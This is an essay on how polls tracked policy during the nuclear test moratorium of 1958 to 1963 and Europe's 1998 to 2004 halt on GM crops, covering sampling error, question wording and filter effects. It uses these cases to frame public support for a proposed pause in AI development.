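# Public opinion polling during the nuclear testing and GMO controversies

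## Two moratoria, a proposed AI pause, and how to read the polls

Twice in the second half of the twentieth century, governments halted the use of a technology while pollsters were asking the public about it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear weapons tests from 1958 to 1961, and in 1963 they banned all but underground tests by treaty. The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, from about 1998 to 2004. Both halts were moratoria, which are temporary stops to an activity, whether a law imposes them, rivals agree on them or officials fail to act. Since 2023 pollsters have asked similar questions about artificial intelligence, and in many of their surveys most people favour slowing or pausing its development. It is hard to judge how closely such majorities are related to what governments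 then do while the matter is still open, but for the two older cases both the polls and the outcomes are on record.

### Nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The explosion spread radioactive fallout around the world. Some of it fell on people on nearby atolls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose fate the Japanese press followed closely. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement", which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes as one of the earliest efforts to stop testing. President Eisenhower's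 administration briefly considered a halt but went on testing.

Negotiations on a ban began at the United Nations in May 1955. They stalled for three years because the two sides disagreed about verification and kept tying a test ban to other arms control deals. In the summer of 1958, while scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret tests, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop testing once that autumn's series was over. The American halt began on 31 October. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped as well. The moratorium had no treaty or inspections behind it. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, declared it "through unilateral public statements".

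That makes the 1958 moratorium hard to classify. In a unilateral halt one country stops whatever the others do, while in a bilateral agreement rivals agree to stop together (the term here also covers agreements among three or more countries). The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 was a set of separate promises, each of which made sense only as long as the other side kept its own. A person could easily favour that arrangement and oppose a unilateral halt, so it matters a good deal which of the two a pollster described.

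The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the next April. There was pressure to test on both sides. The National Security Archive (2003), in its introduction to documents on the making of the treaty, notes the push within the United States for tests of small tactical weapons. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty addressed fallout but did not limit the arms race. Most of the 1,030 US tests that Brookings counts over the whole nuclear age took place underground.

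### GM crops in Europe, 1998 to 2004

Nobody announced the European halt when it began. Companies needed authorisation under Directive 90/220 to market a GM crop in the EU, and the last one came in October 1998, according to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law. After that, applications piled up. At a meeting of environment ministers on 24 and 25 June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would act to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Six more countries (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden) signed a milder statement in favour of a "thoroughly precautionary approach". The Canadian government's chronology, *Dispute Settlement*, treats the two declarations as formalising a moratorium that had existed in practice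 since 1998. Canada had an interest in that reading because it was suing the EU, and six of the twelve applications then waiting were for canola that Canadian farmers already grew.

The five countries behind the stronger declaration held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers. Approval required 62 votes, so together they could prevent the Council from approving any crop. The European Commission had the power to approve a crop when the governments deadlocked, but chose not to use it.

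New legislation on labelling and traceability was in place by late 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the European side denied that there had ever been a moratorium. But the WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006), although the end date is only the month the panel was established. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* dates the moratorium from 1998 to 2004. Between February 1997 and August 2000, six governments used a safeguard clause to ban EU-approved GM products on their own territory, and some of these bans predate both starting dates.

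### What an AI pause means

An AI pause is a proposed halt to training or developing the most capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories carried on, and as of early December 2026 no government has imposed a pause. President Trump rejects even a slowdown (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). In September he and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A bill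 from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop the most advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules, but it faced long odds in Congress when they unveiled it (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), which would regulate development without halting it. Anthropic has come closest to a halt. On 30 November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, which is how far it behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the delay,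 and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

### Samples and sampling error

A survey of a thousand people can represent a country of millions because of how those people are selected. A random sample selects people by chance, with a known probability of selection for every member of the population. The pollster draws names from a register or addresses from a list, and interviewers cannot substitute others. In a quota sample, the pollster tells each interviewer how many people to find in each group, such as women, people under forty, or people at each income level, and the interviewer chooses whom to approach. The finished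 sample matches the population on the quotas but may differ in other ways, because interviewers tend to approach people who are easy to find and willing to talk.

The large American firms relied on quotas until the 1948 presidential election, when Gallup's last poll gave Harry Truman 44.5% of the vote and he won with about 49.5%. An inquiry by the Social Science Research Council blamed, among other things, interviewers' freedom to choose respondents within their quotas and a late swing after polling had stopped. Gallup moved towards random selection in the following years, while many European firms kept to quotas for decades. Many of today's online polls closely resemble quota samples, because people volunteer for a panel and the pollster selects and weights them until they resemble the census.

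Chance alone makes the results of random samples vary. If a share *p* of the population holds some view, results from samples of *n* people have a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 samples in 100 fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. That distance is the margin of error. It is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote the margin for *p* = 0.5. With 1,500 people, a common sample size for Gallup in the 1950s, the standard error is √(0.25/1,500), or 0.0129, and the margin is 2.5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 people, about the number interviewed in each member state for the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, the margin is 3.1 points.

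Changes over time are harder to establish because both surveys contribute error. For two samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 0.0224, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. If support for a halt rises from 50% in the spring to 53% in the autumn, chance could easily account for the whole rise. The margin is even larger for small subgroups, such as 5.7 points for a result based on 300 young people within a larger survey.

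All of this depends on random selection. In a quota sample, nobody knows the probability that a given person would be included, so results may cluster around a wrong figure, and a bigger sample will only make them cluster more tightly. Gallup's five-point miss on Truman was twice the margin that the formula gives for 1,500 people. The margin on a quota sample or a volunteer panel is therefore best read as the least error one should expect. Polls measure trends somewhat more reliably than levels. A pollster who makes the same mistake every time will still pick up a real shift, provided the question is a trend question, one repeated in the same words from survey to survey.

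### Wording, filters and missing "don't knows"

Question wording can cause errors much larger than sampling error. The standard demonstration is Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), which compared two similar groups of Americans. In one group, 46% said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. In the other, 62% said it should not allow them. The two answers mean the same thing in practice, but people are evidently more reluctant to "forbid" than to "not allow". Excluding people without an opinion also changes Rugg's results, raising the 46% to 54% and the 62% to 75%, so that a minority for forbidding the speeches becomes a majority.

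A filter question, such as "have you heard of this?", has a similar effect because it determines who gets the next question. In an invented example, a pollster interviews 1,000 people about a moratorium and 600 have heard of it. Of those, 330 are in favour, 180 are against and 90 do not know. Support is then 33% of the public, 55% of those who have heard of the proposal, or 65% of those who have heard of it and hold a view. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could print any of them under the same headline. Leaving out the filter creates another problem, because some people will give an opinion on a proposal they have never heard of. When George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third offered an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first made it easy to say they had no opinion.

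"Slow", "pause" and "ban" are different AI policies, and the people closest to the subject distinguish between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take longer over safety work and adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for less than that. They wanted government support for developing the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants much more. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, the signatories and Lifland could all answer yes to a pollster who asked whether AI should slow down.

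### Three tests of tracking

Tracking is the match between opinion and policy, and one can test it in three ways.

The test of *level* is whether the majority agrees with the policy in force. Commentators use it most because it needs only one poll. It is also the easiest test to pass by accident, because on a yes-or-no question a government that ignored the public would still agree with it fairly often. Wording and filters affect the level in particular, so a result near 50% is weak evidence either way.

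*Movement* is a stricter requirement. If opinion matters, support for a halt should rise before or around the time governments impose one and fall when they lift it. Checking this requires polls that asked the same question before and after the policy changed, and opinion has to shift by more than the roughly 4.4 points by which two samples can differ through chance. There are only five policy changes to check, three in nuclear policy (1958, 1961 and 1963) and two in European policy on GM crops.

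The test of *order* is whether opinion or policy moved first. A shift in opinion that came only after a decision cannot have caused it, although a politician may act on a shift he sees coming. An earlier shift may have caused the decision, or something else, such as news of fallout, may have moved both the public and the government. The order is hard to establish when polls are infrequent. The Eurobarometer covered biotechnology in late 1996 and not again until late 1999, so both candidate dates for the start of the GM moratorium, October 1998 and June 1999, fall between the two surveys.

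So far, only the level test can be applied to an AI pause. Governments have not changed course, so there is no policy change to compare with the timing of a shift in opinion.

### Who leads whom

Political scientists have three broad accounts of why opinion and policy match when they do. In the account most favorable to democracy, leaders follow the public because they want to win elections. The classic evidence is Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), which collected 357 cases from 1935 to 1979 in which American opinion on a policy shifted significantly. Policy moved the same way in 153 cases, moved the opposite way in 78, and did not move in 120 (6 were unclear). When policy changed, it went with opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closer for large, lasting shifts and for salient issues, meaning those that matter a good deal to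 people compared with others. Page and Shapiro also judged that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against concluding that government responds to the public in all cases.

Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that most survey questions measure whether people want more or less of something than they now have. If *P\** is the amount of policy the public wants and *P* the amount it gets, the answer reflects the difference, *R* = *P\** − *P*. When government supplies more, *R* falls even if *P\** has not changed, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room is warm. American opinion on defence and social spending followed this pattern, with fewer people wanting further increases after budgets rose. A test of whether opinion has moved has to allow for this effect. If support for "stricter controls" drops after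 a moratorium begins, the reason may be that people are content with the moratorium.

The rival account holds that leaders shape public opinion. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold a jumble of half-formed considerations on any issue and pick up more from the politicians and experts they hear and trust. When leaders agree, attentive citizens drift towards the shared view, but when leaders split by party, their followers do too. Both theories predict that opinion and policy will match in level, but under Zaller's, the leaders' statements, if not the policy itself, should come before the shift in the polls.

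On the third account, organised minorities decide. This could happen because, as Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains, a small group with a lot at stake finds it easier to organise than a large public in which each person has only a little to gain. The best-known later challenge to Page and Shapiro, which Page himself co-wrote, supports this account. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. It found that, after controlling for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect on what government did. Average citizens still got what they wanted fairly often, because they and the affluent often wanted the same things. A moratorium could therefore have a solid majority behind it, and pass the test of level,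 even if that majority had little influence on its adoption.

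## American polls on nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

American pollsters asked about nuclear tests dozens of times between the Bravo explosion and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but seldom repeated their wording. Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic survey group, interviewed national samples, while the Minnesota Poll and the Iowa Poll each covered one state. A week before the treaty talks were due to open in Moscow, President Kennedy's pollster, Louis Harris, reported on a national survey in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (1963). Thomas Graham compiled 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites, with the full text of the questions, in *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1989), a chapter of a doctoral thesis at MIT.

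Between 1954 and 1958, American opinion on nuclear testing appeared to swing by more than sampling error can explain, but the changes may partly reflect how the questions were worded. In April 1954, a month after Bravo, 71% told Gallup that the United States should go ahead with its hydrogen bomb tests. In April 1957, 64% wanted it to agree to stop, but the question supposed that "all other nations, including Russia" had agreed to stop as well. In April 1958, when the question mentioned only the United States, 60% did not want it to stop.

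Later accounts of these polls often overlooked the difference between the questions. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, an advocacy group's press summary, puts both questions into a single series on support for a ban. Beside the 1958 question, it notes that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the previous October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong* (1997) likewise treats 1958 as the one exception in four decades of majority support. A PeaceVoice article reports that 63% of Americans supported a test ban in the 1957 and 1958 polls, without mentioning any condition.

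### Stopping alone and stopping together

Graham argues that the public saw two issues in what politicians and campaigners treated as one. He separated questions about whether American tests should continue from questions about an agreement with the Soviet Union to end them. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60% supported continued testing and 28% opposed it. Average support for an agreement was 67%. If the 60% and 67% averages described the same people at the same time, at least 27% would have held both views. The two views are compatible, since someone could think it dangerous for the United States to stop alone but desirable for both sides to stop together. Graham thinks that when a question did not say what the Russians would do, people assumed they would carry on testing.

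In a NORC survey of March 1955, about half of the respondents supported both continuing American hydrogen bomb tests and an international agreement to end testing. NORC first asked whether the United States should continue its tests or stop them now, and 80% said continue while 15% said stop. The interviewers then asked the 80% whether it would be a good or a bad idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement ending the tests, and 62% of them called it a good idea.

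| Position in March 1955 | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Stop American tests now | 15% |
| Continue them, but favour an agreement by all countries to stop | 50% |
| Continue them and oppose an agreement | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

Graham adds the first two rows and concludes that 65% supported a joint ban. A newspaper could have reported the same interviews as 80% for testing or as 65% for a test ban. NORC directly measured only the 50%, because it never put the second question to the people who wanted to stop at once. The 65% assumes, reasonably, that they would also have supported a joint ban. The order of the questions probably did not inflate support for the ban, since the people who were asked the second question had just told an interviewer that testing should go on.

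Most people who supported a joint halt to testing doubted that Russia would keep to it. In April 1957, 64% of Americans told Gallup they would stop testing if every country did, while 87% of Minnesotans thought the United States could not count on Russia to halt its tests. In July, the Minnesota Poll described a Soviet offer of a two- or three-year halt with supervision, and 80% still expected Russia to break the agreement. In September 1958, with talks about to begin, 67% expected them to fail and 21% expected them to succeed. It is easy to support a ban that one does not expect to happen, so the averages for a joint halt are better evidence of what people would have liked than of the risks they would have accepted.

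### From Bikini to the moratorium

The results are easier to follow with each question beside its answer.

| Date | Poll | Question in brief | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead | Graham |
| March 1955 | NORC | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop | Graham |
| February 1956 | NORC | Same question | 83% continue | Graham |
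| April 1957 | Gallup | Should the US agree to stop if all other nations do? | 64% yes, 28% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| April 1958 | Gallup | Should the US stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Carry out this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them? | 62% carry out, 24% cancel | Graham |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Is it a good or a poor idea to start testing again? | 28% good, 51% poor | Graham |
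| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of US tests after Russia resumed? | 89% approve | Graham |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Should the US resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no | Graham |
| April 1962 | Iowa | Same question | 61% yes, 23% no | Graham |
| July 1963 | Harris | Favour a test ban agreement with the Russians? | 73% favour, 17% oppose | Harris |
| August 1963 | Gallup | Should the Senate approve the treaty? (only people who had heard of it) | 63% yes, 17% no | Graham |
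| October 1963 | Iowa | Favour or oppose the US signing the treaty? | 69% favour, 13% oppose | Graham |

Fewer Americans supported nuclear testing in 1946 than ten years later. Before the first peacetime tests at Bikini that year, 43% backed them on one question and 51% on another. People were already protective of the programme, however, and 66% opposed letting representatives of other countries watch. In three surveys in 1955 and early 1956, NORC asked the same question and found that between 80% and 84% wanted tests to continue. Some of the increase since Gallup's 71% in 1954 may be due to wording, because Gallup first told people that some wanted to call the tests off and NORC did not.

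The April 1958 result is best compared with NORC's figures, because neither question mentioned Russia. On that comparison, opinion had moved in the opposite direction from the one the Sputnik note suggests. In three years, the share who wanted the United States simply to stop testing had risen from 15% to 28%, and the share who did not want this had fallen from 80% to 60%. The change is large and came before the moratorium, but its size is uncertain because different organisations asked the two questions in different words. An average over the whole period hides this apparent growth in support for a unilateral halt, which remained well short of a majority.

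### The trouble with Stevenson's name

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, campaigned for a halt to hydrogen bomb tests. Graham argues that voters rejected the proposal because Stevenson either called for a unilateral halt or failed to make clear that it depended on the Soviet Union. Other accounts differ. Time's *The Campaign* reports that in a televised speech that autumn, Stevenson recalled proposing that the United States announce its willingness to stop, call on others to follow, and resume if they did not. It describes the idea as sounding unilateral in April and more like a treaty by the autumn. Steiner, in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, thinks Stevenson meant a joint moratorium. Eisenhower, however, told voters that a "unilateral" announcement would be foolish.

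In October and November 1956, NORC used Stevenson's terms to ask people whether they approved of his idea that the United States "take the lead in offering to stop" its tests, "assuming Russia and England" did the same. That condition should move the question from Graham's group on continued testing to his other group. Yet he keeps the November question in the continued testing group when he measures how opinion divided by party, education and other traits.

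This question is a problem for any rule based on reciprocity alone, whichever answer people gave. If most disapproved, the promise that Russia and Britain would also stop testing was not enough to persuade them. If most approved, voters had rejected only Eisenhower's description of Stevenson's proposal, not the proposal itself. Graham's own analysis suggests that partisanship also affected the answers, because the question named Stevenson and so partly measured opinion of him. Opinion on testing split sharply along party lines during the campaign and for six months afterwards, but hardly at all for most of the rest of the period, as Zaller's theory predicts.

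Who proposed a ban mattered in other cases too. In January 1958 Gallup asked about a joint halt of two or three years but introduced it as a suggestion from Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier. Graham calculates that average support for a joint ban rises from 67% to 73% if three questions are left out. One presented the ban as a Russian proposal, one followed a filter question, and one tied the treaty to Barry Goldwater, the Republican senator who opposed it. Graham considers these questions poor measures of support, and they are poor measures of support for the idea of a ban alone. But real proposals have authors and opponents, so the lower figure would have been a better guide for a politician considering a test ban.

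### Opinion during the moratorium

Graham concludes that the public did not want the moratorium and that Eisenhower acted against majority opinion. The polls of that spring support him if the moratorium counts as a unilateral halt: 60% of Americans did not want to stop testing, and 62% of Minnesotans wanted the Pacific tests to go ahead. If it counts as a joint halt, the April 1957 poll contradicts him, since 64% favored one. Neither kind of question described the conditional promises that made up the actual moratorium.

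Once the halt was under way, pollsters described it sometimes as a joint agreement and sometimes as an American action alone. In November 1959 Gallup told people that the United States and Russia "have made an agreement to stop testing" and asked whether they would like it to continue for another year. Four months later the Minnesota Poll told people only that "our government" had carried out no tests for more than a year, without mentioning the Russians. Even so, 51% thought resuming tests was a poor idea and 28% thought it was a good one. Graham counts this as the only survey between 1945 and 1963 in which a majority opposed American tests in the atmosphere. The poll covered only Minnesota, and 51% is too close to half to establish a majority, but a 23-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The interviewers had also just asked people to name the advantages and disadvantages of testing,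 which may have made them think of fallout.

Less than two years earlier, the same pollster had found 62% in favor of testing in the same state. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people had grown used to the halt, so that by 1960 resuming tests was the risky change, as stopping them had been in 1958. Wlezien's thermostatic model would predict the opposite shift in opinion.

By January 1961 support for testing had returned. In Graham's collection, Minnesota Polls in January and July and a Gallup poll in June all show majorities for resuming tests. All three came before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September, so opinion turned against the halt before either government abandoned it. Graham sees this as a return to normal, but the questions had also changed. In 1960 the Minnesota Poll had described a year without tests. It now told respondents that the United States had stopped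 "in the hope of working out a treaty" and that no treaty had followed, then asked what the country should do "in view of that". Gallup's June question also mentioned the lack of a permanent agreement. Some of the shift was probably real, since the talks had in fact produced no treaty, but the polls cannot show how much.

After the Soviet tests, polls showed clear support for resuming American tests. In September 1961, 89% of Minnesotans approved of the decision to resume, and a special Gallup survey found majorities in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles in favour of testing. The new American tests were underground, however, and people were slower to accept atmospheric tests. Gallup found that opponents of atmospheric tests outnumbered supporters in November, but that this had reversed by January 1962. By March, at least 60% were in favour. The January shift came before Kennedy's announcement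 on 2 March that atmospheric tests would resume, but some of the March support may have been a response to his speech. In Iowa, where pollsters repeated the same question, support rose from 55% in November to 61% in April, a rise only a little larger than chance could produce.

### The treaty and Gallup's filter

In Harris's survey of July 1963, 73% favoured a test ban agreement with the Russians, 17% opposed it and 10% were not sure. Only 47% approved without conditions, while 26% attached terms: 11% would support a ban if Russia kept its word, 11% only with inspection, and 4% if it was on American terms. Nearly all the opponents expected Russia to break the agreement. In the same sample, 82% approved of the decision to resume testing in 1961 when the Russians did, and 10% disapproved. At least 55% (73 + 82 − 100) must therefore have both favoured a ban and approved of resuming tests. Graham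 identified his two issues without this survey, but it strongly supports them because it does not depend on comparing different samples or on how anyone sorted the questions. He dates the first Harris polls that revealed the depth of support to the weeks after negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, but Harris had published this one on 8 July.

There is little sign that the 11% who insisted on inspection stopped supporting the treaty, although it contained no provision for it. Graham reports that support ranged from about 60% to more than 80% in polls published during the Senate debate.

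Gallup's figure from August depends on a filter. Its interviewers first asked whether people had heard or read about the partial ban, and 77% had. Only those people went on to the question of whether the Senate should approve it. In Graham's collection, 63% of them said yes, 17% said no and 20% had no opinion. Converted to shares of all adults, the result is:

| Answer | Calculation | Share of all adults |
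|---|---|---|
| Approve the treaty | 0.77 × 0.63 | 49% |
| Do not approve it | 0.77 × 0.17 | 13% |
| Heard of it, no opinion | 0.77 × 0.20 | 15% |
| Had not heard of it | 1 − 0.77 | 23% |

Gallup's 63% means that about half of adults had heard of the treaty and wanted the Senate to approve it. Leaving out people without an opinion would raise support to 79%. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gives slightly different figures for the same question (61%, 18% and 21%) and describes the 61% as a share of "the population", without mentioning that it covers only people who had heard of the treaty. By those figures, 47% of all adults supported the treaty.

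The treaty was still popular, with supporters outnumbering opponents by almost four to one whichever base is used for the percentages. The filter shows how many people had no view, or no knowledge, of a treaty that governments had just signed. In Iowa that October, 69% were in favour when asked without a filter. The comparison is rough because the Senate had approved the treaty by then and Iowa is one state, but some of the extra support very likely came from people whom Gallup's interviewers would not have asked.

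### Fear of fallout

Historians have often treated fallout as central to public opinion on nuclear testing. "A full-blown fallout scare pervaded the nation," Paul Boyer writes in *From Activism to Apathy*. Graham agrees that there was a public controversy and that worry increased, but doubts that it did much to turn people against testing.

In March 1955, 17% of Americans polled could correctly say what the fallout of a hydrogen bomb was, and by November 1961, 56% could. Graham calls this the largest gain in public knowledge on any nuclear or arms control issue. Much of the gain came after the spring of 1957, when a third of Americans told University of Michigan interviewers that they had not heard of radioactive fallout, and only 27% could state any facts about it. In April 1957, 52% thought that fallout from the current tests was a real danger, and a year later more people than not expected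 it to threaten the health of future generations.

Yet only 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or sign a treaty, or seemed worried enough to do so. Some of the surveys give enough detail to check this estimate. In Minnesota in May 1958, 44% of those who wanted to cancel the Pacific tests said it was mainly because of fallout, or about 11% of all respondents. In Iowa in November 1961, 32% opposed atmospheric tests, and 36% of those opponents gave that reason, or about 12% of all respondents. In Harris's survey, 10% named cutting fallout as their reason for approving a ban.

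Graham offers several explanations. People saw the danger as distant. In November 1961, 61% did not think there was enough fallout in the air to harm anyone at the time, although many believed that it could cause cancer, other diseases and birth defects. People also saw benefits in testing. In July 1957, 60% accepted the argument that tests were necessary to develop nuclear power for peaceful uses, and 49% were persuaded by the prospect of bombs with less fallout, which made the fear of fallout a reason for more tests. Finally, people who feared fallout could still be more afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union, and distrust of the Soviets did not ease. In late 1961, 79% thought that Khrushchev was bluffing when he offered a test ban as part of total disarmament.

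Graham also reports that in Gallup's survey of April 1957, 29% both thought fallout a danger and wanted the United States to join a general halt to testing. If the two opinions had been unrelated, about 33% would have held both (0.52 × 0.64). This too suggests that people who feared fallout were no more likely than others to want an agreement.

The reasons people gave probably understate the role of fallout. Minnesota's interviewers asked for the main reason, and someone worried about fallout might have put the cost of the tests or the horror of the bomb first. In Harris's survey, 16% said they wanted to find a way to end the tests, which does not explain why they wanted to end them. The 11% of Minnesotans who cited fallout were also nearly half of those who wanted to cancel the tests. Fallout could have been the main cause of the opposition, including its growth between 1955 and 1958, without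 ever persuading most people. The polls are good evidence that there was no frightened majority demanding a halt, but weaker evidence that the fear did not matter.

### How much people cared

How important nuclear testing seemed to the public depended heavily on how pollsters asked. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, 1% mentioned nuclear testing in three surveys in 1959 and 3% in a fourth. During the 1956 campaign, between 1% and 5% named it among the important election issues. In December 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing again, 3% of Minnesotans wanted Congress to deal with it first.

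Closed questions gave much higher figures, averaging 34% in Graham's collection. The six results in that average range from 17% to 60% and measure rather different things. In 1957, 60% said they would be very interested in a news story about whether atomic tests affected their health. In March 1955, 46% told NORC that they took a great deal of interest in the tests, while in another survey in January 1955, 23% said they had recently talked with friends about atomic or hydrogen bombs. For 17% of Minnesotans, the hydrogen bomb tests were a major issue in the 1956 election.

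Comparisons within a single survey are more useful, because the format is the same for every topic. In NORC's March 1955 survey, more people took a great deal of interest in hydrogen bomb tests than in the Formosa (now Taiwan) crisis (36%), German rearmament (29%), relations with Latin America (23%) or the United Nations (20%). In the 1957 survey, the health effects of atomic tests ranked third among nine news stories, behind new treatments for disease (70%) and the causes of economic depressions (63%). Graham concludes that interest was moderate. People paid more attention to testing than to most diplomacy, but less than to war, their health and the economy.

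### Was opinion volatile?

Gabriel Almond, a political scientist, argued in 1950 that Americans knew and cared little about foreign affairs, so their opinions shifted with their mood. Eugene Rosi, who studied opinion on nuclear tests in the 1960s, thought it fitted Almond's description. Rosi had noticed, before Graham did, that people answered differently when a question included the Russians, but he still judged their attitudes volatile. Graham replies that Rosi looked only at 1954 to 1958 and that most of the apparent volatility disappears once one separates the questions that included the Russians from those that did not.

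Graham's evidence is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. For continued testing it is 14.5 percentage points, or 12.6 without the 1960 Minnesota result and two questions about atmospheric tests. For a joint ban it falls to 10.7 after he drops the three questions he considers unrepresentative. He calls this relatively stable. But with samples of about 1,500 people, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. The actual spread is roughly eight to ten times as wide, so either opinion or the question wording changed, and averages of differently worded questions cannot show which.

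Trend questions can show whether opinion was stable, as Graham argues, or moody, as Rosi does, but there are few of them. Answers to NORC's question on continued tests barely changed between January 1955 and February 1956, which supports Graham. In the winter of 1961 to 1962, answers to Gallup's similarly worded questions about atmospheric tests went from more people against than for to a clear majority in favour within four months. That supports Rosi, although a public that responds to a series of Soviet explosions is not necessarily moody. The long record of support for a joint ban has a gap between January 1958 and July 1963, when Graham's list contains only one national question that asked the general public whether it wanted a joint halt, Gallup's of November 1959. Graham may well be right that support held steady through the moratorium and its collapse, but there is little polling from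 those years to confirm it.

Graham finds that one group, the attentive public, changed its mind. He defines this group as people with more education, higher status or a declared interest in the subject. In 1955 and 1956 they were less supportive of a test ban than everyone else, but they became more supportive than the rest after Eisenhower began to speak in favour of an agreement in 1957. This is close to what Zaller would expect. The wider public had already backed a joint ban in 1955, so it cannot have learned the idea from Eisenhower's change of position. Graham's finding about the attentive public rests on only five surveys, and one of them, Gallup's of April 1957, was taken just as Eisenhower's position was beginning to shift.

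## Polls on nuclear testing outside the United States

When the moratorium began in 1958, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons. France joined them in 1960. Pollsters in all other countries were asking about foreign tests. Americans who wanted to stop testing had to weigh fallout against the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union, while people in Japan or India could oppose all testing without their country giving up any weapons. A foreign poll on testing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the question concerned the country's own tests, another country's or all tests.

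### Britain

In April 1957, a month before Britain's first hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, 44% of respondents to a British Gallup poll disapproved of the decision to carry out such tests and 41% approved. Even if Gallup interviewed 2,000 people, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4 points, so the country was in effect evenly split. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, said that the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was out of touch with public opinion if he attributed the agitation to Communist propaganda. Gaitskell had a point, since 44% of the British can hardly have been taking their views from the Communist Party, although the public was not united against the tests.

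Answers about the bomb itself depended heavily on wording. In March 1955 Gallup asked whether Britain should make a hydrogen bomb, and 54% were in favour and 32% against. Two months later it offered a choice between making the bomb and using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Support for the bomb fell to 33%, with 53% preferring peaceful uses. The second question probably lowered support by offering an attractive alternative, though opinion may also have moved a little between the polls. The government saw no need to choose between the two, and had announced both a hydrogen bomb and twelve nuclear power stations early that year.

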